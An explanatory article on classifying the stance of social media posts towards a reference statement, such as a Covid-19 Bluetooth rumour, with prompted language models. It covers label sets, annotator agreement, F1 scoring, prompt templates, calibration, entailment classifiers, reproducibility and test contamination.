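# Zero-shot stance classification of social media posts against a reference statement with large language models

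## What it means for a post to support or refute a statement

Stance classification is the task of identifying the position a text takes towards a target. The target can be a politician or a policy, but for people who track rumours it is usually a full sentence that could be true or false. The older way to automate the task is to train a classifier on a large set of labelled posts. A shortcut is to give the post and the statement to a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and can follow written instructions, and ask what position the post takes. Researchers call this method zero-shot when the model gets no labelled examples and no training for the task.

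Take the statement "Vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals", a rumour from the Covid-19 pandemic, and four posts about it:

1. "It's true, everyone who has had the jab shows up as a Bluetooth device."
2. "There are no electronics in a vaccine. Nobody is broadcasting anything."
3. "Has anyone actually checked this Bluetooth story?"
4. "omg my dad got vaccinated yesterday and I just connected him to bluetooth"

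The first three posts are invented and easy to classify. Post 1 supports the statement, post 2 refutes it and post 3 does neither. Post 4 is harder. It is a sample of the task in *FACT-GPT* (Choi and Ferrara, 2024), a paper on matching tweets to claims that fact-checkers have already debunked. The model is told to assume that the tweet is true, then answer *entailment* if the claim would also be true, *contradiction* if it would be false, and *neutral* if one could not say. The paper prints *entailment* as the answer for post 4.

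The answer is defensible under those instructions, because if somebody's father really did pair with a phone the day after his injection, then at least one vaccinated person emits a Bluetooth signal. But few readers would take the tweet as sincere. Its author is more likely making fun of the rumour, and a reader asked whether the author believes it would probably say no. The question "If this post were true, would the statement be true?" can therefore have a different answer from "Does the author believe the statement?" The answers can also differ in the other direction. Someone who writes "Finally, people are talking about the Bluetooth thing" probably believes the rumour, but the post could be accurate even if the rumour is false.

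Models can also take a post literally without being instructed to. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) reports that a language model extracting claims from tweets sometimes took sarcasm at face value or attributed a quotation to the person who posted it. With the *FACT-GPT* wording, though, even a model that made no mistakes could answer *entailment*, because the instructions call for the literal reading.

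### Stance, sentiment and entailment

Work on stance usually starts from a definition by the linguists Biber and Finegan, quoted in *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (Hardalov, Arora and colleagues, 2021), of stance as "the expression of a speaker's standpoint and judgement towards a given proposition". *Stance Detection*, a guide for political scientists (Burnham, 2023), shortens this to how an individual would answer a proposition. Stance differs from sentiment, which is the positive or negative emotion in a text. "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" expresses positive sentiment but a stance against Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" answers the question of whether its author will vote for Biden but carries no emotion; an enthusiast could have written it, or a dejected progressive who sees Biden as the least bad option.

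Sentiment helps to predict stance, but even perfect knowledge of it is far from enough. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) tested this on 4,163 tweets about five targets, which people had labelled for both stance and sentiment. The test took the human sentiment labels as given and, for each target, used whichever rule for turning sentiment into stance gave the best result. This idealised system scored 53.1 out of 100, averaged over the targets. Always guessing the most common stance scored 40.1, and a simple trained classifier that used only short runs of words and letters scored 58.0. Sentiment falls short because it can differ from stance. For example, most of the tweets about atheism opposed it, but most of them also used positive language.

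A text entails a second text, called the hypothesis, when a person who reads the first would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The standard is everyday inference, not logical proof. For example, Burnham counts Donald Trump's tweet "It's freezing and snowing in New York – we need global warming!" as entailing the hypothesis "Trump supports global warming".

The hypothesis in that example is about Trump, not the climate, and the two questions about the Bluetooth tweet differ in the same way. Entailment can be used for either question, depending on the hypothesis. "Vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals" gives the question in *FACT-GPT*, while "The author believes that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals" gives the question about stance. Mohammad and colleagues describe stance detection as a special case of entailment in which the hypothesis is always about the person, so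 the classifier has to infer the author's attitude as well as the meaning of the tweet.

Burnham's definition of stance detection also takes context into account. A text T gives its author A a stance S if a human who reads T with context C would infer that T "expresses support for S". Context covers both what the document contains and what the classifier already knows. Readers with different knowledge can therefore be right to label the same post differently, and some posts don't carry enough context for anyone to judge. A reader who knows how widely people mocked the Bluetooth rumour will see the joke in post 4, but one who has never heard of the rumour may be puzzled. The definition also confines the task to what the text expresses, so it excludes guessing someone's view of abortion from their posts about tax.

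### A topic or a full statement

Mohammad and colleagues supplied the tweets for SemEval-2016 Task 6, a public competition in which 19 teams tried to detect stance automatically. The targets were atheism, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, the legalisation of abortion and one full sentence, "Climate Change is a Real Concern". The instructions let annotators count a tweet as support if it praised an ally of the target, attacked a rival, or merely repeated someone else's approval. In one example, a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate counts as being against Donald Trump. About a third of the tweets expressed an opinion about something other than the target, and 67% of the tweets on abortion contained none of the obvious words for it.

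A full statement is a more specific target than the person it mentions, and a post's stance towards the two can differ. Someone who detests a politician can still think that a rumour about the politician is false. The statement's details also matter. *The COVMis-Stance dataset* (Hou, van der Putten and Verberne, 2022) pairs 2,631 tweets with 111 sentences that each state a piece of Covid-19 misinformation. One of these is that Queen Elizabeth II had tested positive for the coronavirus. A tweet paired with it reports that Prince Charles had tested positive and that the Queen was in quarantine. The right label is *neither*, because the tweet mentions the Queen, her family and the virus but doesn't report whether she tested positive.

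The main source of stance labels for rumours is the RumourEval competition. *SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and explained that, unlike the previous year's task, its target was "an entire statement, rather than individual target concepts". The statement is a rumour in a tweet, and the posts to classify are mostly the replies beneath it. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2018) defends defining a rumour as information that is unverified when it is posted. A rumour may therefore turn out to be true, and a stance label doesn't indicate whether it is.

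A post can refute a statement without proving it false. A reply of "nope" to a rumour is enough, because stance is about what the author thinks. The word *refutes* is also used in fact-checking, where the FEVER dataset labels whether Wikipedia passages support or refute a claim. Hardalov and colleagues point out that FEVER is about what the evidence shows, not what an author thinks.

### The label sets, and what merging them loses

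SemEval-2016 used the labels *favour*, *against* and *neither*. RumourEval used four labels, all of which appear in a thread about the 2014 Sydney café siege. The first tweet reports gunmen and hostages and says ISIS flags are on display (*support*). One reply says they are not ISIS flags (*deny*). Another asks how the author knows (*query*). A third links to more news from the scene (*comment*). Entailment tasks use *entailment*, *neutral* and *contradiction*.

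Newer datasets introduce further variants of the stance labels. Ameen, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *TruthStance*, label comments on Truth Social as *for*, *against* or *neutral* towards the claim in the post they reply to. Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, sort Reddit comments on false claims into *belief*, *fact-check* and *other*. They add that fact-checks tend to be explicit, with evidence or a flat contradiction, while belief is often implicit, emotional or sarcastic.

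All of these fit into three labels, more or less:

| Source | Target | Supports | Refutes | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad and colleagues | mostly a person or topic | favour | against | neither |
| Derczynski and colleagues | rumour in a tweet | support | deny | query, comment |
| Choi and Ferrara | debunked claim | entailment | contradiction | neutral |
| Hou and colleagues | false or misleading statement | favour | against | neither |
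| Ameen and colleagues | claim in the parent message | for | against | neutral |
| Lee and colleagues | false claim | belief | fact-check | other |

The last column loses information by merging *query* and *comment* into *neither*. A question is more useful than a change of subject for finding out whether a rumour is true. Derczynski and colleagues note that certain patterns of questions and comments can point to a false rumour. They also observe that comments often express support implicitly, since people who doubt a story tend to object. Merging the two labels therefore groups people who doubt a rumour with people who implicitly support it.

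Some stance labels also fail to separate neutrality from missing evidence. The SemEval questionnaire let annotators choose between "the author is neutral" and "there is no clue", but they chose the first for fewer than 1% of tweets, so Mohammad and colleagues merged the two. That was reasonable for their data, but it means that *neither* in SemEval almost always indicates missing evidence rather than a balanced view. Prompts for current models still merge different cases. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026), for example, uses *neutral* for posts that have no discernible stance, are unrelated, are merely informational or are too ambiguous.

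When the reference is a full statement, the largest loss from using only three labels may be in posts that address a similar but different claim. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Categorising Fine-to-Coarse Grained Misinformation*, gave 1,722 tweets one of eight labels relative to a fact-checked claim. Merging those labels into three would leave 522 tweets that support the claim, 194 that refute it and 1,006 that do neither. But 175 of those 1,006 spread a similar falsehood, for example one with a different person or medicine in it, and another 56 debunk one. Nearly a quarter of the *neither* tweets therefore take a clear side on a similar claim. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose. If the question is about the exact statement, *neither* is the correct label for these tweets.

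### Where the right answers come from

Models are scored against gold labels, reference answers that usually come from human annotators, who do not always agree. For SemEval-2016, at least eight people judged each tweet, and on average 73.1% of them chose the majority label. Mohammad and colleagues then removed the 28% of cases in which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed, which raised the average to 81.85%. The test therefore excludes the posts that people found hardest, and annotators still differed from the majority almost one time in five on the posts that remain. In RumourEval, agreement was 63.7% overall, 81.1% for tweets that started a thread and 62.2% for replies.

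When one label dominates, the raw percentage of agreement overstates how well annotators agree, because two people who nearly always choose *neither* will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed share of agreement and c is the share expected by chance, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Ameen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76, and Hou and colleagues report 0.67. Jiang and colleagues, with three annotators per tweet, report 0.67 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. By convention these values count as substantial agreement, but annotators still disagree on many posts, and on those a model could give a sensible answer and be marked wrong.

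Some gold labels have weaker support than that. Hou and colleagues automatically labeled 604 tweets *against*, more than half of all the *against* tweets in the dataset, because a search for links to fact-checking articles had returned them. This assumes that whoever shares a fact-check agrees with it, and the tweet's text alone may not contain enough information for a model to infer the label. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of Reddit comments on the war in Gaza, one trained annotator supplied all the human labels. The language model matched 87% of them, and the paper warns that this figure measures consistency with a single rater.

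A gold label records what a post conveys to a reader, which is not always what its author believes. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars et al., 2021) compared annotators' readings of tweets with the same users' survey answers on Trump, masks, vaccines and lockdowns. With neutral survey answers excluded, around 30% of the users whose tweets looked pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer in the survey. Some had changed their minds in between, but the passage of time could not explain the whole mismatch. The targets were topics and a person, so the 30% may not carry over to full statements, but the distinction between what a post conveys and what its author believes probably does.

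Agreement was also low when annotators had to infer a stance that the tweet did not state. Neither annotator felt very confident about 61% of the lockdown tweets, and Krippendorff's alpha on those tweets was only 0.40.

### One set of answers, three scores

Suppose that a model labels 100 posts, with these (invented) results:

| Gold label | Model: supports | Model: refutes | Model: neither | Total |
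|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 24 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Refutes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Neither | 6 | 2 | 52 | 60 |

The model correctly labels 24 + 4 + 52 = 80 posts, so its accuracy is 80%. But it correctly labels only four of the ten posts that refute the statement (middle row).

F1 shows this because it is calculated separately for each label. Precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of posts with that gold label that the model labels correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

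- *Supports*: P = 24/33 = 0.73, R = 24/30 = 0.80, F1 = 0.76.
- *Refutes*: P = 4/7 = 0.57, R = 4/10 = 0.40, F1 = 0.47.
- *Neither*: P = 52/60 = 0.87, R = 52/60 = 0.87, F1 = 0.87.

Macro-F1 is the average of the three labels' F1 scores, 0.70, so each label counts for a third, however rare it is. A model that labeled every post *neither* would reach 60% accuracy here, but a macro-F1 of only 0.25.

SemEval-2016 averaged only the F1 scores for *favour* and *against*, which for the table above gives (0.76 + 0.47)/2 = 0.62. The *neither* posts still matter a little, because the eight that the model wrongly labels *favour* or *against* lower its precision, but the 52 it labels correctly do not directly raise the score. The same hundred answers yield 80%, 0.70 or 0.62 depending on the scoring rule, so comparing papers that use different rules can easily mislead.

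In 2017, RumourEval scored stance by accuracy. Most replies were comments, so always answering *comment* scored 0.741, higher than four of the eight teams. The winner scored 0.784. For the next edition, *RumourEval 2019* (Gorrell, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2018) proposed macro-F1 over *support*, *deny* and *query*, leaving out *comment*.

Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because a few posts with a rare label can change it substantially. If the model in the example had correctly labelled two more of the refuting posts that it called *neither*, accuracy would have risen by two points and macro-F1 by about six. Refutations are often the rare label in real collections. In Choi and Ferrara's test set, only 90 of 1,225 pairs were contradictions.

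### Who wants the labels

Fact-checkers want stance classification because false claims come back. A tool that recognises a new version of an old rumour saves them from checking it twice, and one that detects rebuttals shows where somebody has already answered it. Gorrell and colleagues describe fact-checking as largely manual and struggling to keep up with the volume of online material. Platforms want help with moderation. Researchers want to measure how rumours spread and what people say about them, and Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, list elections and public health among the main applications. Governments are interested too, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded part of the work on *FACT-GPT*.

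A moderator looking for every copy of the rumour may well want to include the joke about the vaccinated father, since some readers will take it seriously, but a researcher estimating how many people believe the rumour has to exclude it.

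## How a language model turns a prompt into a label

The process starts with a search, because nobody can afford to put every post on a platform through a language model.

### Finding the posts

The simplest search uses keywords. For the Bluetooth rumour, a researcher might collect every post that contains "bluetooth" and a word beginning with "vaccin". Of the four example posts, that search finds only post 4, the joke. Post 1 has "jab" instead of "vaccine", post 3 doesn't mention vaccines, and post 2, the only rebuttal, doesn't mention Bluetooth. Searching for "bluetooth" alone would add posts 1 and 3 but still miss the rebuttal, and it would also return many posts about headphones.

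A similarity search is more flexible. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and keeps the posts whose lists are closest to the statement's. This can match "jab" with "vaccinated", but it needs a similarity cut-off, and indirect posts are the most likely to fall below it. *Tutorials on Stance Detection using Pre-trained Language Models* (Chuang, 2023) gives the example of a tweet that praises pregnancy, "planned or unplanned", and opposes abortion without mentioning it.

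The model never receives the posts that the search misses, so they don't lower its measured accuracy. If the search misses more rebuttals than endorsements, as the keywords above do, the rumour will look more widely believed than it is, even if the model labels every post it receives correctly.

The keyword search also affects how much background knowledge the model needs. Burnham points out that most posts found with the keyword "Roe v. Wade" won't explain that supporting the ruling means supporting abortion rights. In Burnham's collection of texts about Donald Trump, human coders disagreed on 19.5% of the texts that named him and 34.0% of those that didn't.

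### Filling in the template

A program then inserts the statement and the post into a fixed template. For post 4, the complete prompt might be:

```
Task: Decide what position the author of the post takes towards
the statement. Do not judge whether the statement is true.

Labels:
supports = the author agrees with the statement or passes it on
           as true
refutes  = the author disagrees with the statement or presents
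           it as false
neither  = the author takes no position, only asks a question,
           writes about something else, or is too unclear to tell

Statement: "Vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals."

Post: "omg my dad got vaccinated yesterday and I just connected
him to bluetooth"

Answer with one of these and nothing else:
{"stance": "supports"}
{"stance": "refutes"}
{"stance": "neither"}
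```

The first sentence makes this a question about the author, unlike the *FACT-GPT* wording, so recognising the joke gives no grounds for the label *supports*. The second sentence separates stance from fact-checking. The definitions settle borderline cases, such as how to label questions. The statement appears in full because its details matter. The quotation marks show where the post begins and ends, which helps if the post contains text that looks like an instruction. The last lines fix the form of the answer so that a program can read it. The choice of label words can also change the answer, as a later section describes.

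Loose definitions in a prompt cause errors that look like bad judgement by the model. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, had a model grade how specific students' study goals were. On ten conversations, its agreement with experts was very low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22). Its explanations showed that it was also giving credit for goals that were measurable and actionable, which the instructions had not ruled out. After several rounds of revising the prompt, alpha reached 0.89. Ten conversations are too few for the exact figures to be very reliable, and a prompt will look better on the examples used to tune it than on new ones.

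Most hosted models accept a system prompt, which sets the model's general behaviour, and a user prompt. Fang and colleagues put the task and the output format in the system prompt and the text to be judged in the user prompt. If the post is a reply, the template also needs the earlier messages. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* includes them with an instruction to use them only to interpret the post.

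### From scores to probabilities

The model processes the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a score for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose that the model has reached the place in its answer where the label belongs, and that for now only the three label words count:

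| Label word | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| supports | 2.1 | 8.166 | 0.60 |
| refutes | 1.4 | 4.055 | 0.30 |
| neither | 0.3 | 1.350 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 13.571 | 1.00 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to all three would leave them unchanged. *Supports* scores 0.7 higher than *refutes*, which makes it about twice as probable.

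In practice, other tokens also get some of the probability, because the model might start its answer with "The" or "Based". If those tokens had a total probability of 0.20, the labels would have probabilities of 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. Dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 again.

Some labels take several tokens. If the vocabulary has no single token for *refutes*, the model might have to produce "ref" and then "utes". If "ref" has a probability of 0.30, and "utes" has a probability of 0.98 after "ref", the label's probability is their product, 0.294. Multiplying puts long labels at a disadvantage, since four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of only 0.66. One remedy is to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for those four tokens.

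### From probabilities to a recorded label

The program that runs the model can either always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Greedy decoding labels the example post *supports* every time. With random draws, two runs would give the post different labels 54% of the time.

A setting called temperature controls the randomness by dividing every score by its value before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.78, 0.19 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A temperature of zero means greedy decoding, which Burnham recommends for classification. Greedy decoding makes the labels more stable but hides how close each decision was, since a label with probability 0.60 looks the same as one with 0.99.

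Next, a program has to extract the label from the model's text. This step, called parsing, is easy to get wrong. For example, a parser that looks for the word "supports" will find it in "This post neither supports nor refutes the statement". Many services can prevent this by restricting the model to tokens that fit an allowed answer. This controls the form of the answer, but doesn't improve the judgement behind it. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tried such a constraint in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. Accuracy changed by less than a point, and a few answers were still invalid.

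In their main test, Ibrahim and Zaki gave 19 language models 7,977 texts from 18 labelling tasks, including stance. The number of unusable answers ranged from 9 (0.1%) for GPT-5.6 Sol to 392 (4.9%) for Mistral Medium. Two other models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.3, at first returned many empty answers because they had used up their token allowance on reasoning. Ibrahim and Zaki dealt with this by turning reasoning off for Kimi and down for GLM.

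Studies differ in how they score invalid answers. Ibrahim and Zaki exclude them, while *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* counts them as errors. If 4.9% of a model's answers are invalid and 80% of the rest are correct, its accuracy is 80% by the first method and 76% by the second.

A post can also go unlabelled because the model refuses it or the provider's content filter blocks the request. This was rare in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*. A filter rejected one of the 3,006 English texts sent to Qwen3.8-Flash, and the other models returned a valid answer for every text. Rumours about violence or sex may well trigger filters more often, in which case the missing posts would not be a random sample. The usual response to any failure is to retry, and that test allowed up to three retries for models that received one text at a time. Retrying works well when a connection drops,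 but it's less useful for a malformed answer at temperature zero, because the same prompt will usually produce the same answer.

### Why confidence need not match accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, but calibration alone does not show which labels to distrust. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

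The softmax does not guarantee this. A probability of 0.60 for *supports* means that the word is a likely continuation of the prompt, which depends partly on how common the word is and how the prompt is phrased. The alternative is to ask the model for a number, such as "confidence: 90", but that number is also generated text, and models produce some numbers more often than others. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values across a dataset of film-review sentiment, and that more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Having so few values limits the choice of threshold. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate, but the next available threshold, which raised accuracy to 98.7%, required setting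 aside 39.7%.

Many of the strongest models don't return usable token probabilities, so the only available measure of their confidence is the one they state. This was true of all 19 services that Ibrahim and Zaki used, so they asked for a number from 0 to 100. They compared stated confidence with accuracy using expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If all the answers had a confidence of 0.9 and 70% were right, the error would be 0.20. The median error over 15 tasks ranged from 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.333 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On the median task, Luna gave 86% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9, and only 64% of those were right. These medians exclude stance, which was a pilot task, so they show how much current models differ on similar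 work but not how well calibrated they are on stance.

Asking a model how confident it is can also change the label. On the stance task, the extra line in the prompt changed accuracy by between −6.7 points (DeepSeek V3.2) and +1.8 points (Opus 5).

*B-CARE* (Sabbaghan and Caragea, 2026) tested stance directly, using three open models from 2024 and 2025 and 5,206 texts, mostly about people and topics. It measured whether a confidence signal ranks wrong labels as riskier than right ones, which matters more than calibration to someone deciding which labels to check by hand. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

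| Signal | AUROC | Errors found by checking the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen label | 0.719 | 37% |
| Probability that the model calls its own label true | 0.685 | 33% |
| Disagreement between repeated samples | 0.562 | 28% |
| Evidence scores from a second model (B-CARE) | 0.735 | 41% |

In B-CARE, the second model rates the evidence for every label from 0 to 3 without being shown which one the first model chose. The risk score is the rating of the strongest rival label minus the rating of the chosen one. When the second model could see the chosen label, AUROC fell to 0.710. Checking a random 20% of the labels would find about 20% of the errors. All four signals do better than that, but even the best misses more than half of the errors.

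Evidence is mixed on whether token probabilities or stated confidence is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one does better can depend on how they are compared. Language also matters. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), the two were about equally well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in English, but in African languages the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. The difference was small on an entailment test, which is closer to stance classification.

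Discarding low-confidence labels can make an estimate less accurate if the model's confidence is unreliable. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, used GPT-5-nano to judge whether sentences from the US central bank's minutes favoured tighter or looser monetary policy, and then related the results to inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with all of the model's labels and 0.026 with only those above 90% confidence.

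A decision model, a new type of system, returns a probability for each option and writes no text. The first commercial one, Jev, appeared in September 2026. Ibrahim and Zaki got no invalid answers from it, and its median calibration error was 0.157, better than 16 of the 19 language models. But on a task about empathy, it gave 78% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9, and only 38% of those were right. They recommend checking confidence against a small set of human labels for each new task.

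### The other route: an entailment classifier

An entailment classifier is a much smaller model, trained to take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and score whether the first entails the second. To use it for stance, a researcher makes the post the premise and writes a hypothesis for each label:

- *Supports*: "The author believes that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals."
- *Refutes*: "The author denies that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals."
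- *Neither*: "The author takes no position on whether vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals."

The classifier scores how strongly the post entails each hypothesis and assigns the label with the highest score. *NEWSCLAIMS* (Gangi Reddy, Chinthakindi and colleagues, 2021) used this method on sentences from news articles about Covid-19, with only two hypotheses, one for affirming a claim and one for refuting it.

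The label with the highest score may still be a poor fit. If the three scores were 0.35, 0.20 and 0.30, *supports* would win even though the estimated probability that the post entails it is below 0.5. Burnham notes that a single hypothesis with a threshold of 0.5 would give the opposite result, and recommends trying both methods.

The main weakness of entailment classifiers is that they can draw on little information beyond the text. Burnham's example is "come and take it", a slogan of American gun owners, whose meaning nobody could work out from the words alone. In Burnham's tests, the entailment classifier also lost more accuracy than the other methods when a text didn't name Trump. A researcher can compensate a little by adapting the hypotheses, for instance by writing "the President" where the posts do. A large language model has far more background information from its training, and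 the prompt can supply more. For the Bluetooth joke, the prompt could include a sentence explaining that many people mock the rumour.

Entailment classifiers are fast and cheap to run. The one Burnham recommended labeled the test texts in 13.5 seconds on a graphics processor and in about 17 minutes on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4 took between 35 minutes and six and a half hours, depending on how busy the service was. The classifier was 83% accurate and GPT-4 was 89% accurate, but those results are from 2023 and concern attitudes to one person.

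Ibrahim and Zaki tested a newer entailment classifier, and its results varied widely by task. It beat Opus 5 at recognising emotions, with 66% accuracy against 62%, but did much worse at identifying the role a comment plays in a discussion, with a macro-F1 of 0.29 against 0.70.

Researchers can also combine the two methods. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for User Stance Detection on X (Twitter)*, Gambini, Senette and colleagues (2024) first used an entailment classifier to compare political parties' tweets with full political statements. They then added GPT-4 and Mixtral to compensate for the classifier's limited language understanding.

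### Getting the same labels twice

Researchers can download an entailment classifier and keep it indefinitely, but a hosted language model stays under its provider's control. Fang and colleagues warn that providers may change a model without notice and that older versions may disappear. Once the version used in a study is gone, nobody can rerun the study or label new posts in exactly the same way. Burnham argued in 2023 that researchers should not use models they can't archive as their main source of labels.

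That advice was harder to follow when the best models were all proprietary. On Ibrahim and Zaki's stance task, which uses SemEval-2016 tweets, the downloadable gpt-oss-120b had a macro-F1 of 0.743, compared with 0.758 for the best hosted model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

An open model is fully reproducible only if the researcher controls the copy being run. When Ibrahim and Zaki sent their texts to GLM 5.3 through a routing service, 30 different companies handled the requests. Companies can run the same model with different software and numerical precision, and the resulting small differences in scores can change the label when two options are close. Fang and colleagues note that some variation can remain even with one provider, a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed. With some models, a researcher may not be able to set the temperature.

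A version name such as "latest" points to whatever the provider currently offers, so the same name can refer to different versions over time. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* requested "jev-latest" and recorded that the service had used version 1.13.0.

A request can contain one post or several. Sending several together avoids repeating the instructions, but each post becomes part of the context for the others, and if the model skips one, every later label can end up on the wrong post. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, GPT-5.6 received up to 100 texts at a time and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 25, while the other models received one. Each text had an identifier, and the instructions were to judge it independently. No model was tested with different batch sizes, so batching could account for some of the differences between models. Some providers also offer a discount for uploading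 many separate requests in one file and waiting for the results. This avoids both risks because the model still handles each post on its own.

Fang and colleagues recommend logging the full prompt, the exact model version, the settings and the output for every text. If the provider later withdraws the model, other researchers can still use the log to check the original labels, but not to label new texts.

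## The case for replacing trained classifiers with prompted models

Training a classifier for a new rumour requires labelled posts, which don't exist yet. A research team would have to collect posts, write annotation instructions, wait for people to label several hundred examples and settle the disagreements, and by then the rumour may have stopped spreading. Existing datasets don't help much. SemEval-2016 supplied about 583 training tweets per target, but most of its targets were long-running controversies. Hou and colleagues' Covid-19 dataset covers specific falsehoods but averages only 24 tweets per statement.

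To label posts about a new rumour with a prompted model, the team only has to change one line of the template, replacing a reference statement such as "Vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals" with the new one. The label definitions stay the same, and labelling can start the same day. If the team later decides to treat sceptical questions as refutations, it edits a definition and runs the model again, whereas a classifier's training data would need new labels.

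A team could also train a classifier on old targets and apply it to the new one. That works only if what the classifier learned carries over, and on tweets about politicians much of it did not. P-Stance contains tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, each labeled either for or against. The table compares RoBERTa, a small language model that was fine-tuned, with Flan-T5-XXL, an open instruction-following model from 2022 that was given no examples. The scores are the average F1 of the two labels, out of 100.

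| Target | RoBERTa trained on tweets about this politician | RoBERTa trained on tweets about another politician | Flan-T5-XXL, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 86.8 | 63.4 | 84.4 |
| Biden | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.3 |
| Sanders | 80.2 | 64.0 | 81.5 |

RoBERTa lost between 14 and 23 points when its training tweets were about a different target, and Flan-T5 easily beat that version on all three targets. The Flan-T5 scores are slightly inflated, because each is the best test score from 54 combinations of question and instruction. Another fine-tuned RoBERTa did better than either model in the table on Trump (89.5) and Biden (88.6). Training on the right target therefore still helped, but nobody has that training data for a new rumour.

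### The first studies with ChatGPT

Researchers began making this case within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. In *How would Stance Detection Techniques Evolve after the Launch of ChatGPT?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2022) used a one-sentence prompt to ask the model whether a tweet's attitude to a target such as Hillary Clinton was "favor", "against" or "neutral".

The updated results are for GPT-3.5-0301, a version of ChatGPT. On SemEval-2016 tweets, its average F1 for *favour* and *against* was 78.0 for Clinton, 69.0 for the feminist movement and 59.3 for abortion. A classifier built on BERT, a small language model, and trained on 80% of the tweets scored 69.1, 60.6 and 66.3, so ChatGPT did better on the first two targets and worse on abortion. ChatGPT beat earlier models that had no training on the target by 8 to 24 points across all three.

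*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who often supply training labels. The 6,183 texts were tweets and news articles, and one task was to classify a tweet's stance on whether to keep or repeal Section 230, a US law central to content moderation. Measured against research assistants' labels, ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average across the tasks. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label.

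Two runs of ChatGPT at a low temperature also agreed with each other on 97% of texts, compared with 79% for two research assistants. This comparison is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because two runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes.

Some early results were poor. *Collaborative Knowledge Infusion for Low-resource Stance Detection* (2024) tried ChatGPT on VAST, a test with a wide range of targets, and found that it often labelled texts that took a side as *neutral*. The paper also cites an F1 of only 62.3 from another group's attempt.

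### Had the models already seen the answers?

SemEval-2016 and P-Stance were public long before ChatGPT was released, so its training data might have included the test tweets, or even their labels. This is called contamination, and it can make a model look better at a task than it is.

*Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (Aiyappa, An and colleagues, 2023) describes another, less obvious way for test data to reach the model. OpenAI was updating ChatGPT partly based on what users typed into it, so Zhang and colleagues might have contaminated later versions by running their test. Aiyappa and colleagues repeated the test on two of those versions. The average score over Clinton, feminism and abortion rose from 70.0 in the original test to 78.7 in the 30 January 2023 version, then fell to 71.9 in the 13 February version. On P-Stance, the February version scored almost the same as the original.

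Contamination could explain the rise in January, but so could a better model, and neither easily explains the fall in February. The procedure also changed between versions. In January the researchers entered many tweets into one chat session, so earlier tweets could influence later answers, while in February they gave each tweet its own session. Aiyappa and colleagues concluded that their results neither prove nor disprove contamination. More importantly, they argued that nobody outside the company can rule it out for a closed model.

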